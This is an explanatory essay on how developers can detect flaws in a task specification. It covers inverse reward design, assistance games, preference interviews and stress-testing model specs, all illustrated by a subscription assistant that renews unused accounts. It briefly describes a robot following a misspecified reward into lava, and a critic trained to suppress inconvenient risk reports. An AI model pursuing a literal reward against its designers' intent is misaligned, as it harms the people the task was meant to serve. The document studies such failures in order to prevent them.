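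In theory, a belief model could do better. If its features come from a language model's activations, they may include the exposure of private data even though the developers never listed it. If evaluators have also marked down exposed data in an unrelated task, the learner could apply that penalty here, provided its features represent an abandoned account as a risk. But if no evaluator has ever believed that an output exposed anyone's data, the ratings are compatible with any value for data exposure, including a positive one.

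The critic might mention the risk in words that the developers could read and act on. This is unlikely, because its instructions concern errors in the email, and the email has none. If it were told to look for anything that could go wrong, it might list twenty risks for every renewal. An evaluator with a few minutes per pair could not investigate them all, and if she rated such lists as unhelpful, training would teach the critic to shorten them.

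An AI judge would have to identify the theft without help, and the planted-fault experiment suggests that judges do worse on problems they could not have found themselves. Replacing people with an AI judge also removes the occasional evaluator who has had an old account broken into and would think of the theft immediately.

Even if the critic identifies the risk and the evaluator takes it seriously, she still has to mark on the form which of the two renewal emails is better, and she picks A.

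## Remedies that put the specification itself in question

Evaluators use the form to record which of two emails is better, so they have nowhere to record a doubt that the customer needs either one. To question the task itself, developers need other evidence, such as the situations a designer had in mind, customers' own accounts of what they want, contradictions in the written rules, and complaints from people the system affects.

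### A reward as evidence about its designer

An engineer who writes a reward usually has particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward as evidence about what the engineer wants in those situations, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. In their example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

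Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a path $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, so that weights $w$ give the path a reward of $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$ with a training environment $\tilde M$ in mind. Inverse reward design assumes that she is more likely to write $\tilde w$ the better the resulting behaviour serves her true weights $w^*$ in that environment:

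$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features on the paths the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

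$P(w^*)$ is the robot's starting belief, or prior, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the top of the fraction over every reward Alice could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes, one across four squares of grass and one on dirt that takes two extra steps. If Alice minds each square of grass as much as one extra step, the routes are worth −4 and −2 to her. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth 0 and −2. She could have written a reward that leads to either route, and she chose the one that leads to the dirt. With $\beta = 1$, she would make this choice 88% of the time if she minds grass and 12% of the time if she doesn't, so a robot that initially gave a 50% probability to her minding grass would raise it to 88%.

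Neither route crosses lava, so lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 all predict her choice equally well, and their probabilities do not change. A ranking leaves similar ambiguity about outputs that nobody compared, but here the robot keeps track of the ambiguity.

The robot also has to use that uncertainty when it plans. If the three lava weights are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises its average reward will cross a square of lava to save six steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across a sample of possible weights. In the worst case, the shortcut earns 4 less reward than the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

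Planning for the worst case needs a reference point because the level of the reward matters. If the designers give standing still a value of zero under every set of weights, the robot will move only when moving is better under all of them. In preliminary simulations, the average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point. With that reference point, the subscription assistant would write a renewal by default whenever it was unsure.

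In the main simulations, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers generated the rewards themselves, so the experiments do not show whether the formula describes how engineers make mistakes.

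The same caution that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar lava also keeps it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their method by having the designer compare several reward functions, which gives the robot more evidence than a single reward function would.

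Inverse reward design assumes that the designer got the training environment roughly right, and this assumption is its weak point for the subscription assistant. The training prompts included customers who had stopped using the software from the start, and the developers thought that renewal emails served these customers. The method would treat the reward as evidence that the developers were correct, and would give that evidence more weight at higher values of $\beta$. It could help if the assistant later gained access to login records, because an account unopened for a year would then be unfamiliar, like the lava.

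### Systems that wait for permission

Several of the same researchers had proposed a broader approach in 2016, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and others call an assistance game. In it, a person and a machine both succeed when the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The machine treats her actions as evidence of what she wants, and it can ask her or wait for her decision when that is worth more than acting immediately.

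Suppose the subscription assistant drafts a renewal email and lets the customer veto it. As before, the email is worth 4 to the nine in ten customers who want to renew and −3 to the rest, and sending nothing is worth 0. Sending the email without asking is worth 3.3 on average. If every customer who doesn't want to renew vetoes it, waiting for approval is worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from the assistant's uncertainty, so an assistant that was certain every customer wanted to renew would have no reason to wait.

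This benefit also depends on customers using the veto well. Our customer asked for the email out of habit and may approve it out of habit too. If only one in ten of the mistaken customers vetoes the draft, waiting for approval is worth only 0.03 more than sending the email immediately, which may not make up for the trouble of reading the draft.

Both approaches can fail if the prior is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies each objective's starting probability by how well that objective explains the evidence, so an objective that starts at zero stays at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the prior in their method must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three would probably not capture what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* allows for a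 true reward that the designer could not have written down, but it still needs a prior over true rewards.

If an assistant considers only objectives about the quality of the email, a customer could not teach it to cancel even by telling it she had changed products. A test of how rational she appears might show that something was missing from those objectives, but it would not identify what.

### Interviewing people about their aims

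An interview can bring up aims that nobody has listed. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared interviews with written descriptions and labels in an experiment with 388 people. Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 interviewed some of them, using yes-or-no questions, open questions or borderline cases that it made up. Others wrote a description, and some in the article group labelled existing articles instead.

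The participants then judged new cases. GPT-4 predicted their answers from the information they had given, and the researchers measured how much probability it assigned to the answers people chose. Interviews did better than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. On articles, interviews also did significantly better than labels.

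People who wrote descriptions were too confident that they had covered everything. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread after they saw the new cases. The second question was specifically about the cases they had just seen, so the two ratings aren't exactly comparable. But one participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Developers who write labelling instructions do much the same thing, and they may be just as overconfident about their coverage.

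The researchers still chose the interview topics. A participant could explain when stealing bread is acceptable, but the final test recorded only yes-or-no answers, so it could not measure whether interviews reveal that someone has asked the wrong question.

For the subscription assistant, a useful question would be when the customer last opened the software. If one in ten customers who request a renewal no longer needs it, 30 interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one such customer. At the $12 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, 30 five-minute interviews would cost $30 in participants' pay.

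### Corrections, reasons and comments

Evaluators could also say more about the outputs they already see. Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and argue for a wider range of forms. The table shows what an evaluator who suspected a mistake could express in each form.

| Feedback | Example | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A is better than B | An order for the emails on the screen |
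| Correction | She rewrites A as a cancellation | An output that was not in the candidate set |
| Reason | "A gets the plan's name right" | The criterion she applied |
| Free comment | "Does this customer still use the software?" | A doubt about the request |

Metz and colleagues describe earlier work that treats comparisons, corrections and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. When the evaluator ranks emails, her options are the possible orders of the emails on her screen. When she can rewrite an email, her options include any text she can think of.

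Expressive feedback is harder for a machine to learn from than a ranking. A reward model can use "A is better than B" directly, but someone has to decide whether a comment about unused software calls for a different score, a new candidate, access to account records or a different task. The comment has no effect if the developers' system stores only the ranking.

The reasons people give can also mislead, as when people in the choice-blindness experiment defended responses they had rejected. An evaluator who knows nothing about the customer's circumstances will probably use the comment box to point out that email B has the wrong plan name. A more expressive form can help her report a mistake only if she has some reason to suspect one.

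### Stress-testing written specifications

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. People and AI judges can use these rules to decide which outputs are better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that if two rules conflict, annotators have to settle the conflict themselves. The ranking then records which output they chose, but not that the rules conflicted.

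*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts by examining where models disagree. The premise, according to Anthropic's account of the work, is that models trained on similar principles should not behave very differently unless those principles are contradictory or ambiguous.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 pairs and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflicted. In one request, a user about to address the company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions of each request in which the user leaned towards one value or the other.

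Twelve models answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers measured disagreement as the larger of the two standard deviations. If two of five models score 1 on a value and the other three score 5, the standard deviation is about 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement.

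Three AI judges were used to test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. They compared answers from five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. The table shows how often a majority of the judges found an answer non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | At least one of five answers flagged | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
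| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most for the specification because if five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules. Among scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed, the rate at which all five broke the rules rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real conflicts between rules. For example, one rule requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict information that could be dangerous. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, the model breaks a rule whether it helps or refuses.

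Disagreement is still only a rough guide. Even where disagreement was highest, about nine in ten scenarios had at least one answer that the judges accepted. The judges also agreed only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of their disputes revealed vague wording. When a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted an answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged leaving out established theories to be inaccurate in itself. But a judge that misread a clear rule would produce the same kind of dispute.

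Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and may all resolve a contradiction the same way. The researchers therefore examined the specification's text directly. They split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies, and grouped related rules of equal authority. A language model then searched each group for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a situation in which two rules apply and no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

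The search produced 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand, at a cost of about $11 each. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to reply with only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, while another requires code that runs. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. The other eight candidates show that the method still needs human checking, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed.

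Related studies assume the specification is correct and test whether models follow it. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *SpecEval*, audited 16 models and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that the share of tests in which Claude models violated Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Better compliance is good if the rules are good, but it also makes models follow a mistaken rule more reliably. If they all follow it in the same way, they will no longer disagree about it.

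Neither kind of stress test can find a rule that is clear, consistent and wrong. Suppose the subscription assistant's specification says to carry out clear requests, write politely and get names right. These rules don't conflict, and five models would probably all follow them and courteously renew our customer's subscription. A stress test could set obedience against the customer's financial interests, but it would expose the problem only if someone thought to include an unused account in the scenario. Finding such a mistake requires evidence from outside the specification, such as the patients' blood tests that researchers compared with the health-care algorithm's scores.

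### Who can contest the task

Customers who have paid for forgotten subscriptions already have such evidence, but they don't usually take part in writing specifications. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, make this part of a broader criticism of RLHF. They call their approach sociotechnical, meaning that they study a system together with the people and institutions around it. They argue that many of the harms AI systems cause arise from how people use them, and that an evaluator who judges isolated examples "in the lab" is poorly placed to notice those harms.

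They also criticise the aims that developers commonly give evaluators, which are that outputs should be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers often equate helpfulness with following requests as stated, although a helpful reply may need to question the request. Evaluators asked which of two answers is *less* harmful may have to choose between two harmful ones, just as evaluators asked for the better renewal email may have to choose between two that leave the customer worse off. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that paid evaluators have an incentive to give the ratings they think their employer wants, so those with doubts about the task may not voice them.

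In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), the researchers say that technology-first proposals such as RLHF fall into a "framing trap". They take the term from earlier work, where it means reducing a social problem to its technical part. A team in this trap might respond to unwanted renewals by collecting more labels on renewal emails instead of asking why the assistant writes them without checking.

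The 2025 paper recommends designing an AI system's technology together with the institutions and decision processes around it. Developers, users and others affected by the system would negotiate its safety requirements for each context of use. The paper also argues for smaller models with limited purposes, because it is easier to say what they should do. Limiting models in this way would be a large sacrifice, since much of the value of current systems comes from their generality. The paper does not test whether its recommendations would uncover more faults than existing methods.

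Participation could still reveal conflicts of interest that don't appear in the labels. If the accounting-software company runs the subscription assistant, it earns $200 from each forgotten renewal. Its managers might think the assistant works well while customers disagree. Developers who consulted only the company would not learn about the customers' complaints.

Consultation doesn't settle such disputes by itself. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that reasonable moral disagreement is a particular problem for crowdsourcing values. Zhang and colleagues cite a project in which 1,002 members of the public helped draw up principles for a language model, and report that different groups prioritised conflicting values. Someone still has to decide whose objection changes the task. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory "Living AI Constitution" and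 compares it with successive versions of Claude's constitution, which so far only Anthropic can change.

Outside auditors can contest a task without being asked to, if they can get the evidence. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* explains that outsiders can learn whether a model follows its specification by observing its behaviour or examining the developer's processes, but that both kinds of evidence have significant gaps. An auditor of the subscription assistant would need further evidence to show that the specification itself is wrong. For example, she could compare renewals with login records, but only if the company shared them.

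The main reply to the sociotechnical critique is that rankings are cheap and effective. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback has improved language models in various ways, and cite an estimate that having an AI model rank outputs costs about a tenth as much as paying people to. No company could hold a public consultation on each of the 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT's evaluators ranked. Rankings are also easy to give. Participants in Li and colleagues' study generally found labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing out their preferences.

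This is a good argument for using rankings once the task is right, but it doesn't help a company find out whether the task is right. A few interviews or an audit of unused accounts could lead the developers to change the subscription task, so the assistant checks whether a customer still uses the software and writes a cancellation if she doesn't. The evaluators could then compare cancellation notices, and their labels would teach the assistant to name the right plan and give the correct notice period.
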